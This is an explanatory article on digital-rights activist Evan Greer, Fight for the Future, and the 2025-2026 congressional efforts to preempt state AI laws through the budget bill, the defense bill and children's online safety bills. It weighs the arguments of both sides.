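# Evan Greer, Fight for the Future and the late-2025 attempts to override state AI laws

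## Evan Greer and the ban on state AI laws that failed in July 2025

Evan Greer is an American digital-rights activist and the director of Fight for the Future, a nonprofit that campaigns on online privacy, surveillance and censorship. Tiffiniy Cheng and Holmes Wilson founded the group in October 2011, and within months it was helping coordinate the online protests against two copyright bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act and the PROTECT IP Act. Since then it has campaigned for net neutrality (the rule that internet providers treat all traffic alike), against police use of facial recognition and, more recently, against online age checks. In 2025 it took a side in a dispute over whether states could regulate AI. Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, first through a budget bill and then through the annual defense bill, and President Trump later signed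 an executive order against such laws.

According to Fight for the Future's *Staff* page, Greer develops strategy and messaging for all the group's campaigns, deals with legislators and the press, and steers the response to crises. Sarah Roth-Gaudette is executive director. Some accounts call Greer deputy director, and the biography in the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Evan Greer* gives her pronouns as she or they, but the group has recently used "director" and "she".

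### Greer on Congress and AI before 2025

Greer was commenting on federal AI policy by 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of AI forums with executives and experts. One guest was the head of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that critics accused of training its software on people's faces without their consent. In a statement from Fight for the Future (2023), Greer compared the invitation to "inviting an arsonist to a meeting about fire safety". The line also ran in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*.

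Schumer's "roadmap" for AI legislation followed in May 2024, and Greer responded the same day with a Fight for the Future statement titled *Schumer's new AI framework reads like it was written by Sam Altman*. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, and Greer added in the text that the document read as if "Big Tech lobbyists" had helped write it. As evidence of industry influence, she said that Clearview AI, Microsoft and Amazon got "far more air time" than human rights groups and AI policy experts while Schumer's office prepared the report. She called its treatment of discrimination, civil rights and the harms that AI makes worse "pathetic". She found almost nothing meaningful in it about policing, immigration or workers' rights, though it proposed public money for AI research for the military and for what she called "private sector profiteering". She also saw the lack of any serious discussion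 of open source (software that anyone may inspect, use and modify) as a sign of bias toward the largest companies.

The line about Altman is a jibe, and Greer gave no evidence that any company drafted the text. Her point about access is more modest and better supported, since Clearview's presence at the forums is on record. Neither point bears directly on the later fight over state laws. Greer was judging the contents of a federal plan, and her complaints are about as consistent with wanting strong state laws as with wanting a much stronger federal plan.

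### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which puts federal law above state law. According to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, it applies when a state law conflicts with a federal one, or when Congress intends to be the only regulator of an entire field. In express preemption, a federal statute explicitly forbids states to enforce certain laws.

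How much power the states lose depends on whether the federal rule is a floor, which sets a minimum of protection that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. For example, if Congress required employers to tell job applicants when software has screened them, a state could also require yearly tests of the software for racial bias only if the federal rule were a floor. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has argued for a floor that includes bans on the most dangerous uses of AI.

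The Carnegie Endowment (2025) defines preemption as Congress overriding state laws with national standards. The 2025 proposal was a moratorium that would have banned states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, and it included no national standard. The Institute for Law & AI judged that it would have all but eliminated state regulation aimed at AI "and replaced it with nothing".

### From the House bill to the broadband condition

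The moratorium first appeared on a Sunday night in May 2025, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its text for the budget package that Republicans called the One Big Beautiful Bill. According to MacKenzie's *Reconciliation Provision Would Preempt State AI Laws*, it would have suspended for ten years the enforcement of state laws on AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems", a term broad enough to cover software that scores tenants or job applicants. The committee passed it on 13 May. Before the floor vote, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, Republicans exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties and limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce".

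The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Some members seem not to have noticed the AI section, which PolitiFact put at 450 words. "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there," Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote on 3 June. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill.

Supporters of the moratorium said that a "patchwork" of differing state AI rules slowed American companies in their competition with China. Omaar, in *A Moratorium on State AI Regulation Would Boost U.S. AI Competitiveness*, pointed to more than a thousand AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), the policy group that published MacKenzie's piece, granted that preemption would in principle bring consistent rules and spare small firms high compliance costs. That is a fair argument for a single national rule,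 but the moratorium did not supply one. Because Omaar counted proposed bills, the total reflects companies' fears more than their legal obligations.

Republicans had to redesign the ban to fit the Senate's procedures. They were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, but the Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. A bare ban on state laws was unlikely to pass that test, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, made accepting the ban a condition of funding. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that the Senate text of 5 June required states to accept the ten-year moratorium to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet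 service in places that lack it. The ban was renamed a "temporary pause", and the Senate parliamentarian concluded that it complied with the Byrd Rule, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

Cantwell and Cruz disagreed about how much money a state could lose by keeping its AI laws. The bill added $500 million, or about 1.2 percent, to the $42.45 billion BEAD program. If the condition covered only the new money, a state that valued its AI laws could turn down a small sum. Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, argued that the condition applied to all BEAD money. On her reading, one clause let the agency that runs BEAD cancel its existing commitments to states, and the new conditions, including the moratorium, would apply when the agency committed the same money again. Cruz maintained that the conditions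 applied more narrowly. Weiner (2025), a former chief counsel of the agency, thought in *Senate may force states to choose between AI oversight and universal broadband* that states might well face "a stark choice". A governor unsure which reading would prevail had reason to treat all of the state's BEAD money as at risk.

### The group's email of June 2025

Fight for the Future was campaigning against the Senate text by late June. In an email from Fight for the Future, the writer, who signed as "Alex at Fight for the Future", asked supporters to phone their senators before a vote that weekend. (The group's staff list includes an Alex M., who works on campaign communications and fundraising.)

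Alex began with existing harms, writing that algorithms increasingly decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or an approved insurance claim, with little oversight. Congress was "too broken and slow-moving" to respond, Alex wrote, while states like Colorado and California were "leading the way in enforcing common-sense protections". The footnotes give only weak support for the claim about the states. The Colorado footnote leads to an article about a proposal to extend AI regulation to health and auto insurers, and the California footnote leads to one of the group's own campaign pages, which asked for help in reining in algorithms. On this evidence, some of the protections had not yet been adopted in June 2025. That matters less than it might seem, because a ten-year ban would also have stopped states from adopting them.

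The group had campaigned for years to restrict facial recognition, and Alex warned that the moratorium "could erase years of hard work" on such laws. Alex was right to call this a possibility. At some point in the negotiations, the drafters added a carve-out for "generally applicable" laws, and a statute written specifically against facial recognition would have had trouble qualifying. An ordinary ban on discrimination in hiring or housing had a better chance of surviving because it applies to employers and landlords whether or not they use software, but Alex did not draw this distinction.

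The email also did not distinguish between the House and Senate versions. Alex described the measure both as a flat ban on enforcement and as a threat to the broadband money of states that chose to regulate. By then the Senate text was a condition on funds, so a state could still have kept its laws by giving up the money, though that would have been hard for a state with many rural households without broadband.

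Alex's most durable argument was that the federal government wanted to take away the state rules "without any alternative". Alex accepted that people could disagree about how to regulate AI, but said a ten-year ban shut the discussion down. Fight for the Future's companion web page, *Don't let Congress block AI regulations for 10 years!*, repeats the point, supplies a script for the phone call, and adds a procedural complaint that the policy "shouldn't even be in a budget bill". The group was right about the text then before the Senate, which contained no federal protections to replace the state ones. The same argument would be much weaker against a federal law with solid protections of its own, even one that barred states from setting stricter rules.

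### The five-year deal and the vote

Opposition had spread well beyond digital-rights groups. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with organizations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about the ban's effect on her state's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices from misuse by AI, and on laws against child sexual abuse material.

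On the evening of 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the ban from ten years to five. Gross (2025), in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*, reported that it also made exceptions for some laws with specific aims, such as protecting children or limiting deepfakes. But a state law qualified only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a law that protects people from an AI product usually does so by putting a burden on the product. EPIC concluded that states might still be unable to enforce the laws Blackburn had set out to save. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) went further and judged the compromise worse for the public than the ten-year version.

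The deal lasted about a day. On 30 June, Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced an amendment to remove the entire provision. Cantwell then reintroduced it with Blackburn, who had abandoned her own compromise, and the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1. Gross dates the vote to Monday night, while Demand Progress, an advocacy group that led a coalition against the ban, dates it to Tuesday, 1 July. The dates may differ because the session ran past midnight.

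Not all 99 senators who voted to remove the ban necessarily opposed preemption. At least 52 of the 53 Republicans voted to remove it, although their own committee chairman had defended it for weeks. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, they had little to gain by voting to keep it. Some of the ban's opponents also objected more to this ban than to federal law as such. Cantwell said the result would let senators work together on "a new federal framework". Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that if Congress was not prepared to act, it should not prevent the states from acting. Republican leaders returned to the idea of preemption that autumn, with the defense bill.

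Fight for the Future probably played a small part in the defeat, though its contribution is hard to measure. Demand Progress said its campaigns had led more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about reckless AI policies. Fight for the Future reported 19,767 calls across all its 2025 campaigns in its review of the year, and did not list the moratorium's defeat among its victories.

### Who spoke for the group

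Alex signed the June email, the web page is unsigned, and neither quotes Greer. She may well have spoken about the moratorium elsewhere, to reporters or on social media. She shapes the messaging of every campaign, so she probably helped shape this one's too, and it would be surprising if she disagreed with it.

The coalition letter of November 2025, the subject of Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), lists organizations, including Fight for the Future. Matt Lane, the group's senior policy counsel, made its statement on preemption of 4 December 2025. In Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), a statement published under her name on 14 September 2026, Greer called for "strict regulation" and urged Congress to act, but did not mention preemption or state laws.

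## The attempt to add preemption to the 2025 defense bill

Republican leaders waited four and a half months before they tried again. On 17 November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told the news outlet Punchbowl News that the party's leaders might attach preemption to the annual defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). "We're still looking at trying to do that," he said, according to *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, which opposed the plan.

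President Trump endorsed the idea the next evening. In a social media post quoted by Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, he demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". According to Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, Trump had made no direct public statement during the summer fight, so supporters could hope that this one would persuade reluctant Republicans. Trump also promised that a federal standard could protect children, which had been one of Senator Blackburn's concerns in June.

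### Why the sponsors wanted a must-pass bill

The NDAA authorizes the military's programs for the year, and Congress treats it as a bill that must pass. The 2025 version also supported a pay rise for troops, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025), so voting against the bill over preemption would have meant voting against the pay rise too. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had come through the defense bill.

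The sponsors also gained some freedom in drafting because the Byrd Rule applies only to budget reconciliation, so they no longer had to present a ban on state laws as a condition on broadband money. But they could no longer pass the ban with a simple majority. Lima-Strong (2025) pointed out in *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws* that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which meant at least seven from outside the party even if all 53 Republicans agreed.

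That also gave opponents leverage. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the provision "a poison pill" and promised to block it. Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts sent a letter on 20 November asking fellow Democrats to oppose the whole defense bill if it contained the moratorium (Senator Markey's office, 2025). Punchbowl's reporters thought preemption would be "a really big lift", because party leaders dislike additions that lose votes for the defense bill.

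### A proposal without a published text

The sponsors never published the text of their preemption proposal. MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* reports that the House and the Senate had each passed a defense bill without preemption, so leaders would have had to insert it during the final negotiations. They released no outline of its scope or length. Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025) describes several drafts in circulation on 20 November, ranging from a limited form of preemption to language modeled on California's new Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks. *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, a TechCrunch story reposted by BusinessGhana, cites a source who said negotiators were discussing whether to spare state laws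 on children's safety and transparency. Adams's *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (2025) reported that the precise language was still unknown on 2 December.

Republicans who worked on the defense bill showed little enthusiasm for preemption from the start. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said on 20 November that he had not "been focusing on" the issue. Rob Wittman of Virginia, a member of the House committee, said the same day, "I think that's going to be out." According to Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*, Wittman sympathized with companies facing a "patchwork quilt" of state rules but did not want to remove those rules without a thoughtful framework to replace them.

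Many state officials opposed the plan, including Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* reports that more than 290 state lawmakers from both parties signed a letter to Congress opposing preemption. On 25 November the attorneys general of 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories sent another. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* lists the attorney general of Louisiana, Scalise's state, among the signatories.

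By 1 December, *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported that congressional leaders would not let the dispute block the defense bill. Scalise gave way on 2 December, telling reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but that "we're still looking at other places" (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). The House Armed Services Committee released the final text without the provision on 7 December, and Trump signed the bill on 18 December.

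No single group can take credit for the defeat. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* lists state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers among the opponents. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* adds the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, and says the measure failed because its sponsors didn't offer a meaningful federal standard. That explanation is plausible, since Wittman and Schatz both raised the point. But the sponsors also had problems that had little to do with any campaign. They started late and had no agreed text, and Wittman already expected them to fail before most of the letters arrived.

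### The letter of 19 November

Fight for the Future's documented role in November was signing a letter from more than 250 organizations to the leaders of both chambers of Congress and of their armed services committees. Demand Progress convened the coalition, which included Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Greenpeace USA and New York City Public Schools. The letter's wording is the coalition's, not Greer's. No statement by Greer on the defense bill is easily found, though she may have made one.

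The letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), opens in almost the same words as a letter many organizations had sent in May, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC)'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The May letter cited a numbered section of a published bill. In November the signatories had no bill to cite, but they still wrote of "this preemption language" and "this sweeping proposal". They were in effect arguing against the summer's moratorium, reasonably guessing that the new one would resemble it.

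The signatories began with the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July, which they took to mean that Americans "have rejected preemption as a concept". That overstates it, since several senators who had worked hardest against the moratorium wanted some kind of federal rules. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Fox News he agreed that Congress should create one standard and said it could start by banning chatbots for minors. The signatories also cited a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted to maintain rules for AI and data security. As they describe it, the poll covered whether to have rules, but not whether Congress or the states should write them.

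Their case that states were responding to real harms is stronger. The footnotes cite news reports of chatbots that held sexual conversations with minors or encouraged them to hurt themselves, of biased medical decisions, and of deepfakes (fabricated images) that victimized thousands of women and girls. The signatories said only that two-thirds of states had "considered" laws to fill the gaps in federal protection. They could have used a better figure from the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats that also opposed the plan, which counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states had adopted or enacted that year. The attorneys general gave examples, including laws against sexual deepfakes and against software that helps landlords set rents.

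The signatories then argued that Congress had shown it could not pass comprehensive protections, so preemption would leave people with fewer protections than they had. The July text would have done that, and Schatz made the same complaint about the new plan. In November that outcome was less certain than the signatories implied, because at least one draft in circulation borrowed from California's law and so might have included some federal duties. Even so, the signatories asked for both federal protections and the freedom of states to lead, and a federal ceiling would not have given them both.

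They also made an argument to people who mainly want AI to succeed. They wrote that the industrial revolution and the automobile showed that holding companies accountable for harm "ultimately spurs innovation and adoption", because people use what they have reason to trust. The idea is sensible, but the letter gives no evidence for its historical claim. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute who favors light regulation, drew the opposite lesson in testimony to a House committee. He said personal computers and the internet flourished because Congress let them be "born free" in the 1990s. Each side chose a technology that suited its argument, and neither example shows whether state AI laws help or hinder adoption.

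### Would companies have become unaccountable?

The coalition's boldest claim was that under preemption a company could deliberately design an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". In the next sentence, the signatories wrote that in many cases state regulators would find it "virtually impossible" to learn enough about an AI system to enforce "laws of general applicability, such as tort or antidiscrimination law". This weakened their claim, because it implied that those laws would remain in force.

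Nobody published the wording that would have determined which laws survived, so the best guide is the summer's moratorium. The R Street Institute read the House version as a ban on enforcing laws that specifically target AI. According to IAPP, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended it, said it would not stop states from using consumer-protection law against fraud and deception. On that reading, general discrimination law and tort law would have stayed in force, so parents, for example, could still have sued a chatbot company for damages over negligence. Federal law would also have continued to apply.

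Preemption would have overridden state requirements specific to AI, such as publishing a safety framework or telling customers that they are talking to a machine. The effect on some other rules was less clear. California's Civil Rights Council, for example, had clarified that the state's existing employment rules cover AI systems with an "adverse impact" on protected groups. The underlying ban on discrimination would probably have survived, but a company could have argued that the clarification would not, because it names AI. General laws would also have been less safe if the sponsors had revived the "undue or disproportionate burden" test that EPIC criticized in the five-year compromise. A company that lost a large lawsuit could then have called the damages an undue burden.

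The coalition's point about enforcement is stronger. Suppose a woman applies for fifty jobs and software rejects her each time. To prove discrimination, she has to know that employers used the software and how it scored people like her compared with others. A court can order a company to hand over records showing this, but usually only after she has filed a lawsuit detailed enough to survive an early motion to dismiss. Laws written for AI can produce the evidence sooner. According to the attorneys general, most of the twenty states with comprehensive privacy laws require companies to assess the risks of high-risk automated decisions and let consumers opt out of them. Still, "virtually impossible" goes too far, since state attorneys general can generally demand documents during an investigation, though preemption would have made it harder for them to know where to look.

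The signatories said that preemption would bar enforcement actions in which attorneys general from seven named states had shown interest. Their footnotes give this claim mixed support. The Texas footnote cites investigations of Character.AI and other companies. The California and Massachusetts footnotes cite advice on how existing laws apply to AI, and preemption was least likely to override those laws. The Alabama footnote cites a request that Congress ban the Chinese AI service DeepSeek from government devices, which preemption would not have affected.

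### The patchwork argument

Differences between state AI laws created a real problem that supporters of preemption could point to. Colorado had passed a law that requires developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care against discrimination, which it defines by effects. Texas had passed one that forbids building or using AI with the intent to discriminate, and unequal effects alone do not prove that intent. The laws do not contradict each other, because a company that sells hiring software in both states could satisfy both by following Colorado's stricter rule. But the company would have to pay lawyers to establish that, and to check the law of every other state that has one.

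Those costs weigh most on small firms. American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* argues that large technology companies have hundreds or thousands of lawyers to handle compliance, while even one state's law can be a barrier to entry for a startup or an academic project. The network wanted a temporary pause while Congress wrote a national framework, and Thierer similarly proposed a "learning period moratorium". Obernolte had also argued against waiting, because each new state AI law would make a national one harder to pass. State legislators grow attached to their own laws, he said, and had resisted a federal privacy law for that reason. Trevor Wagener of the CCIA, a technology trade association, told S&P Global (2025) that preemption would cut the government's procurement costs and raise growth.

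Opponents answered that the patchwork of state laws was less inconsistent than it sounded. State lawmakers had worked together to make their laws somewhat uniform, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, told the outlet that the sponsors did not want a federal standard and were only trying "to ban states from doing anything". In a letter of 21 November, the California Attorney General (2025) cited the state's 32 of the top 50 AI companies as evidence that regulation and innovation can coexist. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because California had passed its main law on advanced AI only that September and the law had not yet taken effect.

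The cost to small firms is the supporters' best point, but it does not justify a ban on all state AI laws. California's law applies only to large developers, so suspending it would not have lowered a startup's legal bills, and Congress could have exempted small firms from the broader laws. A pause makes more sense if Congress uses the time to write a standard, but Lima-Strong saw no standard coming. Still, support for one national rule extended well beyond the industry. Emily Peterson-Cassin, the policy director of Demand Progress, said that only "Big Tech executives" and their political allies wanted to stop the states, but moderate Democrats had told Punchbowl that they were interested in a federal AI law that preempts state ones, provided that the standard came first. The *Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws* (2025) from Third Way, a center-left think tank, also supports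 a single federal safety framework but rejects the Republican proposals.

In June 2026, House members Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a bipartisan draft bill. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Demand Progress organized another coalition letter against it. Colin McGlynn, an adviser to the group's education fund, called the state laws at stake "the only legal safeguards we have against these threats", although the draft contained federal requirements for developers and its ban was narrower than the one the Senate had rejected.

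## Fight for the Future's case against preemption, December 2025

On 4 December 2025, two days after Scalise conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for preemption, Fight for the Future objected to preemption in two other bills. These were the House versions of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and of COPPA 2.0, an update to the federal law on children's online privacy. Both would have overridden state laws. Matt Lane, the group's senior policy counsel, wrote in its statement that it opposed this "just like we are against preemption of state AI regulations". He wrote nothing more about AI laws, so his argument for them depends on his argument for state privacy laws.

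According to the Family Online Safety Institute's *The Inconsistent State of U.S. Tech Policy* (2026), several House bills on child safety and privacy would displace any state law that "relates to" their subject. That broad wording could override a stricter state law even if companies could easily obey both it and the federal one.

Lane gave three reasons for opposing preemption: many states had done "what Congress refuses to" and passed meaningful privacy laws; those laws shield people from constant tracking of where they go, how they spend and whom they associate with; and preemption "lowers the ceiling for privacy and protections, rather than raising the floor". The point about Congress's inaction, which the group had also made in its June email, is weaker against a bill in which Congress is acting. The argument about floors and ceilings matters more here, and whether it succeeds depends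 on what the federal rule contains.

### What a ceiling would do to the Illinois biometric law

Lane named no state law, but Fight for the Future had named two in April 2024, when Congress was considering the American Privacy Rights Act, a national privacy bill. In notes published with a statement by Lia Holland, the group's campaigns and communications director, it warned that the bill's preemption clause "ends important state privacy laws like BIPA and CCPA". CCPA is California's general consumer privacy law. BIPA is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), which covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, hand or face.

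Before a company in Illinois collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It may not sell the data, and it must destroy them once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last dealings with the company, whichever comes first. The legislators reasoned that people can change a stolen Social Security number but not their own bodies. A person whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose, or for the actual damages if they are higher. Since 2024, a company that repeatedly scans the same person in the same way owes that person at most one such award.

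Congress might pass a weaker rule that requires a company that scans faces to post a sign, and lets only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) punish violations. Suppose a supermarket chain then posted its signs and scanned 10,000 shoppers in Illinois without asking them. If the federal rule were a floor, the chain would still have broken Illinois law, and could owe the shoppers $10 million for negligence or $50 million for recklessness. If the rule were a ceiling, posting the signs would be enough, and the chain could keep the scans indefinitely and sell them to a data broker without the shoppers being able to sue under BIPA.

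The same federal rule would help shoppers in states with no biometric law, who would at least get a sign, a benefit Lane's contrast leaves out. A single federal law can lower protection in Illinois and raise it elsewhere. Whether that is better overall depends on how strong the federal rule is and how many people already have stronger protection.

BIPA also covers only part of the surveillance Lane described. Face scans can show which shops a person visits and, when a company matches them to receipts, what the person buys. But the act exempts banks subject to federal financial-privacy rules, as well as state and local agencies and contractors working for them, so it does little about police cameras.

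### Whether the 2025 moratorium would have reached it

The House moratorium would probably have left BIPA in force, though a company could have reasonably argued otherwise. The text quoted by the law firm DLA Piper barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems. The definition of an AI system, quoted by the R Street Institute, covered any tool that operates "in whole or in part" using AI. Modern face recognition fits that definition, and requiring companies to get written consent before scanning a face plainly restricts it.

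However, according to Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), the exception for generally applicable laws covered requirements that apply "in the same manner" to AI and to other systems with comparable functions. BIPA seems to qualify because it never mentions AI and requires an employer to get the same written release for an old fingerprint clock as for a new face-recognition camera. The moratorium also barred only a "state or political subdivision" from enforcing the laws it covered, whereas BIPA lets private individuals sue. A company might have replied that a state court enforces the law on the state's behalf when it awards damages.

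Specialists were unsure which state laws a moratorium would block. IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* called the effect on biometric privacy laws "less clear" than the effect on rules about automated decisions, and MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* predicted that the courts would decide.

### What KOSA's supporters and opponents agreed on

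Lane opened by saying that bills like KOSA "have unnecessarily divided advocates for Big Tech accountability". His own group, Fight for the Future, had opposed KOSA for years. The Senate version would give online platforms a "duty of care", which would legally require them to take reasonable steps against certain harms to minors. The group feared that officials would use it to suppress material under political attack, such as information about abortion or gender-affirming health care. In 2024 it was neutral on COPPA 2.0 because it thought the bill carried less risk but did not protect everyone.

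Other critics of the technology companies wanted the duty of care, which the House removed. Sacha Haworth, who runs The Tech Oversight Project and supported the Senate bill, called the House version "toxic and toothless" in a press release (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Lane, by contrast, wrote that some of the House changes moved KOSA toward "being a rights-affirming piece of legislation". He did not specify which changes, but given his group's record, they very likely included the removal of the duty of care.

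These groups all opposed preemption. On 2 December, the day after Haworth's release, the NAACP (2025) urged the House committee to reject bills that weakened state protections, and argued that KOSA and COPPA 2.0 would override them without adequate civil-rights safeguards. On 10 December the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an anti-pornography group that disagrees with Fight for the Future about much else, objected to preemption language in 11 House bills (NCOSE (2025)). NCOSE's *House Guts KOSA of Key Protections & Adds Preemption Clause* attacked the House both for weakening KOSA and for overriding the states. Lane's claim of "broad agreement among civil society and parents groups" was accurate if applied only to preemption.

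The fight over the American Privacy Rights Act offers a precedent. Many of the organizations behind a coalition letter published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2024) took no position on the bill itself but jointly opposed its preemption of state and local laws. Such an alliance is good at stopping a clause but much less useful for writing a federal law, because its members want different ones.

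Lane also had a practical reason to discuss children's bills and AI laws together, because Congress could use a package of children's bills to pass preemption of state AI laws. Three days before Lane's statement, Haworth had accused House Republicans of planning much the same thing. In March 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and its allies wrote to Congress about remarks by Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, who had acknowledged talk of using "a kid's package" to get preemption "across the finish line".

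### Bad state laws and good federal ones

"Let the brightest minds and best advocates across the country lead the way," Lane wrote. State legislatures also hear from lobbyists, and some of the laws they pass are weak. EPIC, which opposes preemption as firmly as Fight for the Future does, made this point in its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, about a federal privacy bill that resembled laws in several states. EPIC told the House committee that the spread of those laws through Republican and Democratic states reflected "Big Tech's influence," not an endorsement of their protections. People living under one of these laws might lose little if a federal ceiling replaced it.

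State laws can also do harm. Fight for the Future opposes laws that make people prove their age online, because they expose users' identities and cut some young people off from information they need. The group regards such laws as censorship, so a federal ban on age checks would be preemption that protected rights. Lane's wording allows for such an exception, because he objected that preemption "in general" takes away "people's protections". But he offered no test for telling protections from restrictions, and critics of technology companies don't agree on one, as their disagreement over KOSA shows.

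Holland called a comprehensive federal privacy law "the number one piece of legislation that we need", but the group objected in its notes that preemption would stop states from responding to new threats. The group thus wanted a federal floor, which would cover people in states without privacy laws and leave BIPA in place.

Supporters of a ceiling reply that a floor has drawbacks too. *COPPA 2.0 and KIDS Act Need Fixes Before They Can Truly Protect* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, criticizes a version of COPPA 2.0 that set only a floor. ITIF expected stricter state laws to follow and some services for children to close because of the expense. That risk is real for small sites. A floor also has a political drawback that the group did not address. Many Republicans will vote for national rules only if they displace state ones, so insisting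 on a floor may mean getting no federal law. That is tolerable for people in Illinois, but people in a state with no privacy law might reasonably prefer a good federal law with a ceiling.

### The White House offer of June 2026

The trade that Bos had described soon became a formal negotiation. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to block state AI laws for three years. In return, it would support KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. Senator Blackburn, who had defeated the moratorium a year earlier, was leading the drafting.

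Blackburn's change of side was less abrupt than it looks. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) attributed her break with Cruz partly to her long campaign for children's online safety bills, and the new package offered her those bills. Her office also promised no "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety", according to IAPP's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that her support would be key to passing preemption. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) showed her thanking the White House by late June for signaling support for the duty of care.

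Fight for the Future had nothing to gain from the package, which contained three things it opposed: preemption, the duty of care and age verification. The choice was harder for groups that had spent years campaigning for the Senate's KOSA, and the offer could have reopened the old division within the alliance of the previous December.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA on 5 August. In a release the same day, Fight for the Future called the bill's duty of care, enforced by President Trump's FTC, "a censorship and surveillance nightmare". Sarah Philips, its campaign director, accused Congress of "political theater" and predicted that the House would reject such bills or the courts would strike them down. The release did not mention preemption or the White House offer. At the end of November, Congress had still not passed preemption of state AI laws in any form.

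### The Obernolte-Trahan bill

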